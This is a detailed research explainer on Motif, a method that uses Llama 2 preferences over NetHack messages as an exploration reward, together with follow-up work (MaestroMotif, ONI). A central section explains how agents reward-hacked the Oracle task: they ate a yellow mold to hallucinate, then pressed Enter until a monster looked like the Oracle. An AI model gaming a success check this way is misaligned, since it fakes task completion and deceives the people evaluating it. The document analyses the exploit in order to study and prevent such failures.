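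The scores give this account some support, since messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages rank near the top. When Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to care only about gold, the messages that rose in the ranking included "You hear someone counting money." and "The door resists!" Neither message means the hero has gained gold, but both suggest there may be some to find.

Other messages fit the idea of anticipation less well. "It's a wall." is among the highest-scoring messages under the default prompt, but it is hard to see what progress a wall leads to. "You kill the newt!" is also among them, but killing a newt is itself a small success, so the high score isn't evidence of anticipation.

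The comparison with a value function is also loose. A true value depends on the agent's situation and on how well it plays, whereas Motif's reward model receives only the message. Klissarov and colleagues say only that anticipation "may explain" Motif's performance. This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would set the scores of messages about doors and passages to zero and measure how much worse the agent plays.

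### Survival, kills and pets

Klissarov and colleagues compared the agents on several measures of play to understand their scores. Agents trained on the score went down through the dungeon as fast as they could, because each new level gives points immediately and often has gold. Deeper levels also have stronger monsters, which these agents lacked the experience to fight.

Agents trained on Motif's reward alone lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience levels. Klissarov and colleagues consider this closer to how people play. Agents trained on both rewards learned to fight and then used that ability to go deeper, where they collected more gold and points. They died sooner than the agents trained on Motif's reward alone, but ended with the highest scores.

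This explains how agents trained on the score could score lower than agents trained on Motif's reward. Going downstairs earns points immediately, but the early death it leads to comes well after the decision to descend and is harder to connect with it. Killing small monsters earns few points at first, but it prepares the hero for the levels where more points are available. Motif's reward is high for those early kills.

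It is harder to say how much of the caution comes from Llama 2's judgement, because Motif's rewards are almost never negative and so favour survival regardless of the messages. Knowing how long the agents with a constant score of 1 survived would help separate the two effects, but Klissarov and colleagues report only those agents' task results.

The agents differed most clearly in how they treated pets, which is also one of the few differences with published figures. The hero starts the game with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, that can help by killing monsters and picking up objects. Agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time (± 0.63%). The score rewards this, because killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone killed the pet 33.4% of the time (± 25.14%), and still got better scores.

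Klissarov and colleagues present the lower rate as evidence that Motif's reward captures a human intuition, since most players wouldn't kill a pet unless the game forced them to. The low scores for kicking the kitten support this, but the cutoff at the median turns them into zeros. The agent therefore loses the game score's incentive to kill the pet but gains little deterrent.

An agent trained on novelty alone would also lack the score's incentive, so it might kill fewer pets too. Without a figure for such an agent, it is unclear how much of the drop from 99.4% is due to Llama 2. The 33.4% rate also has a wide spread. If the ± is a standard deviation across training runs, as in the main experiments, some agents rarely killed the pet while others probably did so more than half the time.

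### Changing what the agent does by changing the prompt

Because the reward comes from written instructions, a designer can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting them. Klissarov and colleagues made three versions of the zero-knowledge prompt, each with an added instruction on what Llama 2 should prefer and what it should never prefer. They then trained new agents on the resulting rewards. The table gives the change relative to agents trained with the unaltered prompt, averaged over five runs.

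| Instruction | What they measured | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer collecting gold; avoid fighting and going down | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Prefer going down; avoid fighting and gold | Dungeon level reached | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Prefer fighting; avoid gold and going down | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

All three intervals lie above zero, so the instructions changed behaviour in the intended direction. However, the table covers only half of each instruction. For example, Klissarov and colleagues report how much gold the gold-collecting agents gathered, but not whether they fought less.

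The episodic count is a likely reason that the instruction to go down had so little effect. Every descent produces the same message ("You descend the stairs."), so the reward for it shrinks sharply after the first time, whereas new kinds of monster and new amounts of gold produce new messages. An agent can therefore earn far more by fighting or collecting gold than by descending, however strongly Llama 2 prefers the message about stairs.

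The rewards also reflected some odd preferences. Under the instruction to go down, one of the messages that rose most in the ranking was "You are lucky! Full moon tonight.", which NetHack prints at the start of a game when the real moon is full, regardless of what the agent does. The message about swapping places with the pet also rose, and Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 took it as a sign of swift movement.

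Attacks on pets score very low by default, but when Llama 2 was instructed to fight, the game message asking whether to attack the little dog rose in the ranking. The instruction made no exception for pets, and Llama 2 applied it to any target. One sentence in Llama 2's prompt can therefore reverse any effect Motif's reward has in discouraging harm to the pet.

Klissarov and colleagues also reworded the default prompt so that it still asked for much the same judgement. They found no significant difference on the score task, with or without the extrinsic reward, but on the Oracle task the rewording led to a completely different strategy. They suggest that a task with many ways to do well, like the score task, is less sensitive to small changes in the reward.

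### Larger and newer annotators

If Motif works because of Llama 2's knowledge of NetHack, an annotator with more of that knowledge should produce a better reward. Klissarov and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion, 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On the level 3 task, with both rewards, agents succeeded more often as the annotator got larger. On the Oracle task, agents succeeded much more consistently with the reward from the 70-billion-parameter model than with the reward from either smaller model.

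Larger annotators also take more compute to run. According to Klissarov and colleagues, labelling 100,000 pairs on older V100 graphics cards takes about 32 GPU hours with the smallest Llama 2 and 72 with the largest. At those rates, the full 500,000 pairs would take about 160 and 360 GPU hours. The smallest model fits on a single card, while the largest needs eight.

When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif in 2024 with the newer Llama 3.1 models, model size no longer made a significant difference on either the score task or the Oracle task. They compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, with five runs each on both tasks, and concluded that the smaller model was good enough for judging these messages. They used it for the rest of their experiments.

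The smallest Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3.1 are almost the same size, so a model of about that size isn't inherently too small to be an annotator. The two results make most sense if an annotator needs a certain level of competence and gains little from exceeding it. On the Oracle task, only the largest Llama 2 seems to have reached that level in 2023, but a much smaller model could reach it a year later. The agent's success probably depended on how well the model judged the messages, which can only be roughly predicted from the model's size.

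There is little evidence for this reading, because the Oracle is the only task on which both papers compare model sizes. It is also a poor test of an annotator, since success depends largely on whether the agent happens to find a particular trick, and even rewording the prompt can change that. With only five runs per model, a moderate difference between the two versions of Llama 3.1 could easily have gone unnoticed. Neither paper measures how often each annotator's labels are correct, which would test the idea more directly than training agents does.

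Klissarov and colleagues expected progress in language models to lead directly to more capable Motif agents. The Llama 3.1 result suggests a limit to this, at least in the early game. Once an annotator can tell that an open door is better than solid stone, a stronger annotator adds little, and the agent's remaining failures must have other causes. One possible cause is that the annotator judges every moment from a single line of text. Zheng and colleagues note that all of these tasks take place at the start of NetHack, where only a small fraction of the game's messages appear. A stronger annotator might still help an agent that got further.

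## How a Motif agent cheated the oracle task

The 30% success rate on the Oracle task includes every episode in which the environment awarded its 50 points. Klissarov and colleagues found that the successful agents almost never went past the first dungeon level, although the Oracle is always on level 5 or deeper. D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a forum post by one of the paper's two lead authors, explains what the agents were doing.

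### A hallucinated Oracle

The agent stays near the start of the dungeon and survives for thousands of steps until it meets a monster called a yellow mold. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. According to NetHack Wiki's *Hallucination*, the effect lasts 200 turns. During that time, monsters appear on the screen as random other monsters, and their appearance keeps changing. Instead of fighting as usual, the agent stands next to a monster until the monster looks like the Oracle, and the environment declares the task complete.

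The trick works because of a flaw in the environment's test for success, which passes if the Oracle's symbol is close to the agent's own on the map. The map shows what the hero sees, which isn't always what is there, so a hallucination can change the result. D'Oro calls this wireheading, which means getting reward by tampering with one's own senses or reward signal instead of achieving the goal.

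Llama 2 only compared pairs of messages, and did so before the agent's training began, so it didn't suggest the trick. The agent probably found it by accident. An agent that kills and eats what it finds on level 1 will sometimes eat a yellow mold, and occasionally a nearby monster will then look like the Oracle. One such accident gives the agent more reward than 3,000 high-scoring new messages would, so training strongly reinforces the actions that led to it.

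Motif's reward probably made such accidents more common. Its highest-scoring messages include many about killing small monsters and two in which the game offers the hero a corpse to eat. The agent therefore had a reason to kill monsters and try to eat them, which is the first half of the trick. It most likely learned to leave the last monster alone because of the task's reward, since Motif's reward encourages fighting.

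### Why the odds are better than they look

A NetHack player who read the post objected that the trick should hardly ever work. The game has about 385 kinds of monster, so a hallucinated monster should look like the Oracle only about once in 385 changes. If its appearance changes once per turn, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in *n* turns is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{385}\right)^n$$

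This reaches 30% after about 137 turns. A beginning hero is unlikely to survive that long next to a hostile monster without fighting back. A pet wouldn't attack, but it moves faster than the hero and tends to wander off. The player also asked whether the test accepts any character drawn with the Oracle's @ sign, which about 80 kinds of monster share. If it does, the agent could walk up to a shopkeeper on level 2 or 3.

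One of Motif's lead authors rechecked the agent's behaviour and the task's code before replying. The test accepts only the Oracle, so a shopkeeper wouldn't pass. But the agent had found that pressing Enter changes the monster's appearance without using game time. The monster can't attack between presses, so the agent can keep pressing until the monster looks like the Oracle.

This fits the NetHack Wiki's description of the rules, which says that a hallucinated monster's appearance changes every time the screen updates, even when someone only asks the game what the monster is. If the player's figure of 385 is right, the agent has an even chance of seeing the Oracle after about 267 presses and a 99% chance after about 1,770. Each press uses one of the agent's steps but none of the 200 turns of hallucination.

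The reply also changes part of the original account, in which Klissarov and colleagues wrote that the agent must avoid aggression and hope to survive the encounter. The Enter key makes the encounter much less dangerous. The harder part is probably staying alive until a yellow mold appears, which still takes more skill than an agent trained only on the task's reward learned.

### The effect of rewording the prompt

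The reworded prompt changed the agents' strategy on this task, though it had made no significant difference on the score task. When Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on both rewards using labels from that prompt, the agents learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle instead of using the hallucination trick.

Unlike the prompts that told Llama 2 to favour gold or fighting, this one wasn't meant to change the agent's behaviour. But very few kinds of behaviour pass the Oracle test, and a small change in the reward may determine which one the agent discovers first.

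Klissarov and colleagues describe the two prompts as very similar in meaning, but some of the differences could matter. The default prompt asks for an analysis of what each message means. The reworded prompt asks for the "meaning and obvious effect" of each message, based strictly on facts, and tells Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. It also puts the advice about raising the score after the instructions for analysing the messages.

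Asking for obvious effects might make Llama 2 give less credit to events that could lead to something good later, such as opening a door. Asking about uncertainty might make it answer "None" more often, which would pull the scores of some messages closer together. Either change could affect the agent's behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues released both sets of labels with their code, so other researchers can check how often the two sets differ and on which messages.

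D'Oro suggests that, with current methods, engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system like this will behave as intended. The experiment shows that an apparently harmless edit can change the outcome. But it tests only one rewording, and whether an agent finds the trick depends partly on luck. Training agents on several more rewordings would show whether the default prompt is unusually likely to produce the trick or the reworded prompt is unusually likely to prevent it.

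### Success only when sober

Klissarov and colleagues changed the test for success to find out whether Motif could solve the task as intended. In the new version, which they call oracle-sober, the agent must stand by the Oracle without hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved the task, though less often than before.

A lower success rate is unsurprising, since the agent now has to survive several levels of the dungeon. The dungeon also splits into two branches, and the agent has to take the one that contains the Oracle. Llama 2's prompt mentioned neither the Oracle nor the branches. Klissarov and colleagues expect that naming the task in the prompt could raise the success rate by encouraging the agent to take the right branch.

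Agents trained on Motif's reward alone did slightly better on oracle-sober than agents trained by other methods, so they may have reached the real Oracle, though very rarely. However, D'Oro reports that such agents never found it on the original task.

The result on the corrected task is better evidence of exploration than the original 30%. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on the Oracle task without learning from human demonstrations, and Motif's agents did so even when hallucinated Oracles didn't count. Zheng and colleagues knew about the trick but kept the original task in their later experiments because it is still a hard problem with a sparse reward. Their success rates can include hallucinated Oracles, so they don't measure how well the agents explored.

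### Did combining the rewards cause the problem?

Klissarov and colleagues call this failure misalignment by composition, in which two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own but an agent trained on their sum misbehaves. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone played sensibly, and neither they nor agents trained on the task's reward alone cheated. Agents trained on both rewards learned to hallucinate the Oracle. The researchers suspect that similar failures could occur in chat assistants, which developers often train on several rewards at once.

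The problem with this argument is that agents trained on the task's reward alone didn't learn anything. D'Oro acknowledges this when he describes the behaviour from the separate rewards as "either an incompetent or a competent one". An agent that never succeeds is not evidence that a reward is safe. The environment would have rewarded that agent for a hallucinated Oracle too, if it had ever seen one.

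So the test for success was already exploitable before anyone added Motif's reward. The reward gave the agent the ability to exploit it by teaching the agent to survive and fight. D'Oro gives a similar explanation, writing that the new abilities give the agent "more surface area to exploit the task reward".

Suppose an agent cares only about the task's reward. Ignoring the other ways an episode could go, it does better by cheating than by going down to the real Oracle if

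$$p_{\text{cheat}}\,\gamma^{T_{\text{cheat}}} > p_{\text{descend}}\,\gamma^{T_{\text{descend}}}$$

where each *p* is the chance that the plan succeeds and each *T* is the number of steps it takes. The 50 points cancel out because both plans earn the same amount. If the agent can cheat successfully 30% of the time but would reach the real Oracle only 5% of the time, it should cheat unless cheating takes much longer. An expert who could reach the Oracle quickly and reliably should go down instead. Motif's reward doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how likely the agent is to succeed at either plan.

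If combining sound rewards creates new faults, reward designers need to test every combination. But if the task's reward was already faulty, they need to fix that reward, and testing it on a weak agent may not reveal the fault.

The corrected task partly supports the view that the test was at fault. Motif's reward and the task's reward were still added together, but agents could succeed without hallucinating once the test required them to. The evidence is limited because the new rule blocks the known trick by design. The agents trained with the reworded prompt had both the flawed test and the summed rewards, yet they went looking for the real Oracle, so those two conditions aren't enough to produce cheating. An agent also has to discover the trick and find it easier than the intended solution.

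Capable systems can learn to cheat without an extra reward to teach them the necessary skills. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two language models that could already program, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on programming tasks with exploitable rewards. Both models reliably learned to exploit the rewards, and also did so in new environments with a different structure. This fits the view that Motif's reward mattered mainly because it made a weak agent more capable.

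However, mixing rewards can itself cause misalignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple environment in which some states are useful only as steps towards a goal. Tilting a correct reward even slightly towards the value of each state can make the best policy under the new reward severely misaligned with the original goal.

For example, suppose the agent gets a one-time reward of 1 for reaching the staircase and a reward of 0.02 for each step it stands at an open door. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing at the door forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, so the agent does better by never going to the staircase.

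Motif's reward could cause this kind of failure because it is also given for events that are useful mainly for what they lead to, though the episodic count reduces the risk. The Oracle trick is a different failure. The agent got the full reward for the goal by making the test pass without reaching it, instead of settling for a step on the way. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adding Motif's reward caused this failure.

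A more direct experiment would start with an agent that has already learned to survive and fight by training only on Motif's reward. Researchers could then train it on the original Oracle reward alone. If the agent learned to cheat, cheating wouldn't require both rewards at once. If it never cheated over many runs, while agents trained on the sum of the two rewards did, training on both at once would seem to matter beyond the skills it teaches.

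The agent might lose its skills before its first success, because it would receive no reward until then and its training encourages some randomness. Researchers could reduce this problem by training it on the game score together with the Oracle reward. If that agent cheated too, Llama 2's preferences wouldn't be necessary for the trick. Klissarov and colleagues' code already includes both versions of the Oracle task and lets users weight the two learning signals separately, so much of the setup for these experiments exists.

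It would be much easier to check how Motif's reward model scores hallucination itself. When the hero eats a hallucinogenic corpse, the game prints "Oh wow! Great stuff!", according to the NetHack Wiki. If this message has a high score, Motif's reward model directly rewarded the agent for starting to hallucinate, and its reward was less harmless on its own than the paper assumed. If the score is below the median, the agent received nothing for the message, and its incentive to hallucinate must have come from the task's reward.

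## Where the compared observations come from and how much they must say

Motif's reward model learns from recordings made before annotation starts, so it can reliably score only events like those in the recordings. If the hero never enters a shop in the recordings, Llama 2 never compares messages about shopkeepers, and the reward model can only extrapolate a score for one from similarly spelled messages.

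Klissarov and colleagues assume that the dataset has "sufficient coverage", but they assume nothing about how well the recorded players played. They don't say how to check a dataset's coverage, and in practice a designer finds out whether it is sufficient by training an agent.

The dataset has to include dull and bad moments as well as good ones. Motif gives no reward for observations that score below the dataset's median, so if the dataset contained only expert play, a beginner might get no reward for opening a door.

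### Recordings without actions or rewards

Motif needs only observations and their captions, while most methods that learn from recordings need more. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from logs without further play, normally needs the player's actions and often the rewards too. Klissarov and colleagues give videos of people playing games as an example of data that is much easier to get than records of actions.

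NetHack has a huge supply of such data. Küttler and colleagues point to the NetHack Alt.org server's public archive of more than five million games, which grows by hundreds a day. *Dungeons and Data* made 1.5 million of the server's games, played between 2009 and 2020, into a dataset of 10 billion steps. According to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), this human part of the dataset has no action labels and stores only the terminal display: the characters, their colours and the cursor position. To imitate these players, an agent would first have to work out which keys they pressed, but an annotator doesn't need the keys because the game prints its messages and the hero's statistics on the screen.

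For Motif, however, Klissarov and colleagues recorded their own agents. They trained the standard Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 agent on the game score for a billion steps with each of ten random seeds, saving 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. They took about ten million observations from the resulting roughly 10,000 episodes. Llama 2 compared 500,000 pairs, which contain at most a million of these observations.

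Saving episodes throughout training adds variety because the recordings include both clumsy early play and better later play. The ten seeds add more, since separate runs can develop different habits. Every episode also has a new dungeon.

### Cutting the dataset down

Klissarov and colleagues tested how much of this variety Motif needs. They labelled each observation with the final game score of the episode it came from, then removed data in two ways:

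- They set a maximum score of 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400, and discarded every pair that included an observation from an episode above it.
- They trimmed both ends of the score distribution by the same percentage (5%, 15%, 25% or 35%), and discarded every pair that included an observation from either end.

They then trained reward models on the remaining pairs, and trained agents on the resulting rewards plus the extrinsic reward. Performance dropped only slightly with a maximum of 700 or a trim of 25%, each of which left about 100,000 pairs. It collapsed with a maximum of 400 or a trim of 35%, which left only a few tens of thousands.

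The result for the maximum of 700 suggests that Motif doesn't need recordings of excellent play, which is an advantage over imitation. Klissarov and colleagues did not test an agent that copies the recorded behaviour, because such an agent typically doesn't outperform the one it copies. Motif's agents clearly outperformed the recorded ones. A hero who dies on level 2 may still have opened several doors, and Llama 2 can prefer those moments without any example of what a better player would do next.

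It is harder to say why performance collapsed, because each cut makes the dataset smaller as well as less varied. A pair survives only if both of its observations do. If a trim removes a fraction η of the observations from each end, and the pairs are random, the share of pairs left is

$$(1 - 2\eta)^2$$

This gives the following estimates, which fit the approximate sizes that Klissarov and colleagues report:

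| Trimmed from each end | Observations left | Pairs left out of 500,000 | Effect on Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 405,000 | small at most |
| 15% | 70% | 245,000 | small at most |
| 25% | 50% | 125,000 | small |
| 35% | 30% | 45,000 | collapse |

Between the last two rows, the range of scores narrows and the dataset shrinks by almost two-thirds. Either change could have caused the collapse. In the notes to their code, Klissarov and colleagues say that 100,000 pairs should roughly reproduce most of their results, but the notes don't cover 45,000 pairs.

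To separate the two explanations, researchers could draw 45,000 pairs at random from the full dataset, where Llama 2's labels already exist, and train a reward model on them. If the agent failed, the small number of pairs would be enough to explain the collapse. If it played well, the narrow range of scores would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also annotate new pairs from the middle 30% of the score range, which should contain about three million observations, to bring the total back to 125,000.

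An episode's final score is also a crude measure of the variety of events in it. A hero who ends with 3,000 points starts on level 1 among the same doors and small monsters as one who ends with 300. Klissarov and colleagues attribute some of the highest scores to lucky dungeon layouts, which need not involve unusual events. Trimming by score may therefore remove fewer kinds of event than it seems to. Counting the distinct messages left after each cut would measure variety more directly.

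### Needing a reward to learn a reward

Zheng and colleagues make a more basic criticism of Motif's data. They argue that collecting a diverse dataset often requires a reward that an agent can already learn from, but Motif is meant for problems that lack such a reward.

Suppose an agent in a maze is rewarded only for opening a locked door. Before it has learned anything, it wanders around the first room, and its recordings show walls and floor. The annotator may be able to judge that finding a key is good, but no recording shows an agent finding one. The NetHack recordings avoided this problem because they came from agents that had learned to fight and go downstairs by training on the game score.

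Collecting the data also takes a long time. Zheng and colleagues count a billion additional steps of play before Motif's agent starts training, but that is the length of one run, and the original recipe used ten. At 20,000 steps per second, those ten billion steps take almost six days, compared with a little over a day to train a typical Motif agent. The extra time is easier to justify when many agents share the dataset, as they did in these experiments.

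The restriction experiments answer only part of the criticism. They show that the recordings don't have to come from agents that play well, but every observation still came from an agent trained on the score, which is a dense reward. The maximum of 700 wasn't especially low either. It left about a fifth of the pairs, which implies that roughly 45% of the observations came from episodes at or below 700, so even the restricted dataset consisted of fairly ordinary play.

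An agent without a useful reward would probably produce data more like the set with a maximum of 400, and Motif failed on that set. The failure seems to support Zheng and colleagues, but the small number of pairs might explain it instead.

A direct test would use recordings of agents that never received the score, which could act at random or learn from a novelty bonus. Küttler and colleagues found that agents with only a novelty bonus make no significant progress through the dungeon. Such agents should still open some doors and kill some newts, though, and Motif gives high rewards for both. Recordings of these events might be enough to train a slightly better agent, whose own recordings would cover more of the game. Zheng and colleagues do something similar with ONI, which labels the agent's observations while the agent trains.

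The criticism is more serious for some tasks than for others. On the score task, the agents Motif is compared with also train on the score, so Motif's data gives it extra experience but no extra kind of reward. On the Oracle task, the data gives Motif both extra experience and an extra kind of reward. If a task has no dense reward and nobody has recorded useful play, Motif has nothing to annotate.

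Recordings of people avoid the circularity, because people can explore a game without a reward function.

### MaestroMotif's five skills

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) added human games to the annotator's data in *MaestroMotif*. They also wanted agents to carry out specific requests, such as finding a shop and selling something there, which a single reward for good play doesn't specify. So their system divides the agent's behaviour into skills and learns a separate reward for each. A language model then writes a program that selects which skill to use when.

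Each skill has three parts, which together make what researchers call an option:

$$\omega = (\mathcal{I}_\omega,\ \pi_\omega,\ \beta_\omega)$$

The initiation function 𝓘 determines whether the skill can start in a given state, the policy π chooses actions while the skill runs, and the termination function β determines when it stops. 𝓘 and β are short pieces of code that return 0 or 1. The policy learns from the annotator's preferences.

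Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues chose five skills and wrote one or two sentences about each for the annotator:

| Skill | What the annotator should prefer |
|---|---|
| Discoverer | Adventurous play on the current dungeon level, such as fighting monsters and finding gold or scrolls, without going up or down |
| Descender | Going down urgently, and never staying on the same level or going up |
| Ascender | Going up a level, whatever the consequences |
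| Merchant | Negotiating with shopkeepers and selling to them, without stealing |
| Worshipper | Using altars to find out whether items are cursed or blessed, rather than to pray |

All five prompts also tell the annotator to reject anything that angers the hero's god. The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It gave a usable answer about 98% of the time, compared with about 90% for Llama 2 in the Motif experiments.

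### Why messages alone were too little

Klissarov and colleagues first showed the annotator only the game's messages, as in Motif, but found that these didn't give it enough context to produce a distinct reward for each skill.

Suppose one hero kills a newt on dungeon level 1 and another kills a newt on dungeon level 4. Both screens show "You kill the newt!", so an annotator that compares only messages has to call it a tie. A tie is fine for judging whether killing a newt is progress, but the Descender should prefer the hero on level 4. Klissarov and colleagues therefore added some of the hero's statistics to the text, including the dungeon level and experience level.

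The current level still doesn't show which way the hero is going. A hero on level 3 may have come down from level 2, which the Descender should prefer, or up from level 4, which the Ascender should prefer. So they described to the annotator how the current state differed from the state 100 steps earlier, an idea they took from work by Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus on language-model agents. The difference summarises the recent past without making the prompt very long. They give the example of a hero whose status is "hungry", who may have been full a short time ago, or may have been fainting and then found food.

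MaestroMotif's performance fell to almost 30% of its full level when the annotator had no statistics, and it fell by a similar amount when the annotator had the statistics but not their recent changes. Current values therefore seem to have helped little without the changes.

These results are consistent with Motif's success with messages alone, because Motif's question was about general progress and a message often contains enough to answer it. The Descender's question is about depth, so the text has to mention depth. A designer can get a rough idea of whether a caption is adequate by checking whether a person could answer the annotator's question from the text alone.

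Longer descriptions also make it harder for the dataset to cover the possible observations, because the same message can appear with many combinations of depth, experience and recent change. The dataset needs enough of these combinations for the reward model to learn which differences matter to each skill.

### What human games added

The recordings for MaestroMotif came from an agent trained with Motif and from the human games in *Dungeons and Data*. When Klissarov and colleagues left out the human games, performance fell. They explain that human play covers more of NetHack's possible interactions and observations.

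Shops and altars are likely examples. Motif agents rarely trade, and even those that Klissarov and colleagues trained specifically to trade averaged only 0.08 transactions. An annotator comparing recordings of such agents would see few sales, whereas human players regularly use shops. The Merchant and the Worshipper therefore probably gained the most from the human games, but this is a guess, because Klissarov and colleagues describe only the effect on overall performance.

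The experiment is a better answer to the circularity criticism than the restriction experiments are, because the human games added coverage without a reward function. But it doesn't show that human games are enough. MaestroMotif's other recordings came from a Motif agent, whose reward model had learned from agents trained on the score. Klissarov and colleagues tested the method without the human games. Testing it with only human games would show whether it still depends on the score.

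NetHack has a public server with years of recorded games, and each recording includes text that describes what happened. Other environments may not have such an archive. Most videos have no such text, so an annotator would need captions or would have to compare the images directly. A new robot or simulator may have no recordings of people at all.

### A separate reward for each skill

MaestroMotif trains each reward model with the same loss as Motif but sets a higher threshold on the scores. Motif uses the median, while MaestroMotif uses the 85th percentile for most skills and the 95th for the Discoverer. A high threshold makes sense for a skill like the Merchant, since most moments in a game don't involve shops.

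MaestroMotif also divides each reward by the cube of a count, but it counts over only the last 20 steps instead of the whole episode. Klissarov and colleagues made this change because a short memory is easier to keep in other environments than a full count. The shorter window should also help the Descender, because one descent has usually dropped out of the count before the next one happens.

The disadvantage is that an agent can again gain reward by repeating an event. Motif's count limits the total reward from repeating an event worth 1.5 to about 1.80 per episode. With a 20-step memory, an agent that repeated the event every 21 steps would receive the full 1.5 each time, or about 700 over 10,000 steps. The termination functions should limit such loops, because they can stop a skill that has run too long.

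The skills train only on these rewards, with no extrinsic reward. They share one neural network, which receives the observation and a label for the active skill. Klissarov and colleagues also tried giving each skill its own output layer, but performance collapsed. They suspect that the skills' updates interfered with one another because some skills ran far more often than others. The Discoverer, for example, ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

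### Combining the skills with code

The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, writes the Python code that controls the skills. The code's initiation functions check the symbols around the hero and the number of items it carries, and let the Merchant and Worshipper skills start only when the circumstances are suitable. Its termination functions stop any other skill when one of those two can start.

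The model also writes a program that chooses between skills during training, based on a strategy the designer describes in words. The strategy is to explore each of the first few levels, go down to a maximum depth, then come back up, and stop for shops and altars on the way.

This program lets each skill practise in the right places. A reward for selling is useless to an agent that never reaches a shop, so the Merchant skill depends on other skills to get the agent there. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, most skills failed to increase their own rewards. When the skills took turns within an episode, the basic ones improved first and then brought the hero to places where the others could learn. Wide coverage therefore matters both in the recordings that train the reward models and in the experience that trains the agent.

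After training, a user can describe a new task, and the 405-billion-parameter model writes a program that combines the existing skills without training them further. The model also writes a small simulation to test its program, checks whether the resulting sequence of skills fits the request, and revises the code up to three times. These revisions improved the largest model's results but made no significant difference for smaller models.

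One of the printed programs handles a task in which the hero must find a side branch called the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then reach the Oracle's level. The program tracks whether the hero has found the Mines and whether it has eaten, and chooses the next skill accordingly. A few lines of code can therefore handle a sequence that a neural network would have to learn over thousands of steps.

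### Results on navigation, trading and longer tasks

Klissarov and colleagues tested MaestroMotif on tasks from the early game. In three tasks, the agent had to reach the Gnomish Mines, Minetown (a settlement deeper in the Mines) or the Delphi (the Oracle's level). Three others measured how often the agent traded with shopkeepers, learned an item's price from them, or used an altar to find out whether an item was cursed or blessed.

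MaestroMotif's results are averages over nine runs, from three trainings of the skills and three sets of programs. The table compares it with three kinds of agent trained separately on each task, which took several GPU-days per task. The first used a Motif reward, the second a reward for similarity between the observation and the task description, and the third the task's own reward plus the game score.

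| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Text similarity | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Prices identified | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Curses or blessings identified | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

They also asked Llama to choose every action, without training an agent. It reached the Gnomish Mines 0.1% of the time and failed completely at everything else.

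The Delphi result is stronger evidence of exploration than Motif's 30% on the original Oracle task. The agent has to reach the right level, so a hallucinated Oracle on level 1 shouldn't count. MaestroMotif succeeded 29% of the time without training on the task, while an agent trained on it with a Motif reward succeeded 2% of the time.

The last column also bears on whether Motif's recordings gave it an unfair advantage. The agents in that column received the game score directly, along with a reward for the task, and still never reached the Delphi. Access to a dense reward therefore can't by itself explain MaestroMotif's success. This doesn't answer the circularity criticism, which concerns whether anyone could collect the recordings without such a reward.

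Three longer tasks combined several goals:

| Task | What the agent had to do | MaestroMotif's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Exit | Move between the first three levels until it had 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then try to quit the game | 24.8% |
| Level Up & Sell | Stay on level 1 until experience level 4, then sell an item to a shopkeeper and survive another 300 steps | 7.1% |
| Discovery Hunger | Find the Gnomish Mines, eat there when hungry, then reach the Delphi | 7.9% |

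Motif, the text-similarity reward and Llama acting alone all scored zero on these tasks. MaestroMotif's success rates are low in absolute terms, but each task requires many steps in the right order.

MaestroMotif relies on a good deal of human knowledge. Its designers chose skills that suit the tasks, including one for shops and one for altars. The request for Discovery Hunger also includes where the Mines branch off and the fact that the Discoverer can find food there. To check whether this information explained the results, Klissarov and colleagues added all of it to the prompts for Motif and for Llama acting alone. Neither improved noticeably on the navigation and interaction tasks. Motif's success rate at reaching the Delphi, for example, went from 2% to 1.7%. The information seems to help mainly when the agent has separate skills that can use it.

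The choice of skills also limits what the agent can do. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible with any combination of the available skills. Adding a skill requires a new description, new preference labels and more training, and the recordings must contain the events it involves.

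## ONI and annotation during training

Zheng and colleagues object that Motif's staged pipeline is slow, because agents can't start training until the language model finishes labelling, which takes several days' worth of GPU time. The frozen reward model also can't learn about situations that the agent reaches only once it plays better than the agents in the recordings.

ONI, which Zheng and colleagues built to replace the staged pipeline, labels the agent's own observations while the agent trains. It needs no recordings, so it doesn't need an earlier reward to produce them.

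### Playing fast and labelling slowly

ONI extends Sample Factory, a program for fast reinforcement learning that splits the work among separate processes. Some processes run 480 copies of NetHack, others choose actions for those copies in batches, and a learner process updates the policy from the results. Zheng and colleagues added a process that puts captions into prompts and sends them to a language model on another machine. When the answers come back, the learner stores them and updates the reward.

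The agent never waits for the language model to answer. Without ONI's additions, the program ran about 32,000 steps a second on one A100 graphics card and 48 CPUs. It slowed to about 30,000 when ONI only stored the labels, and to 26,000 when ONI also trained a classifier on them.

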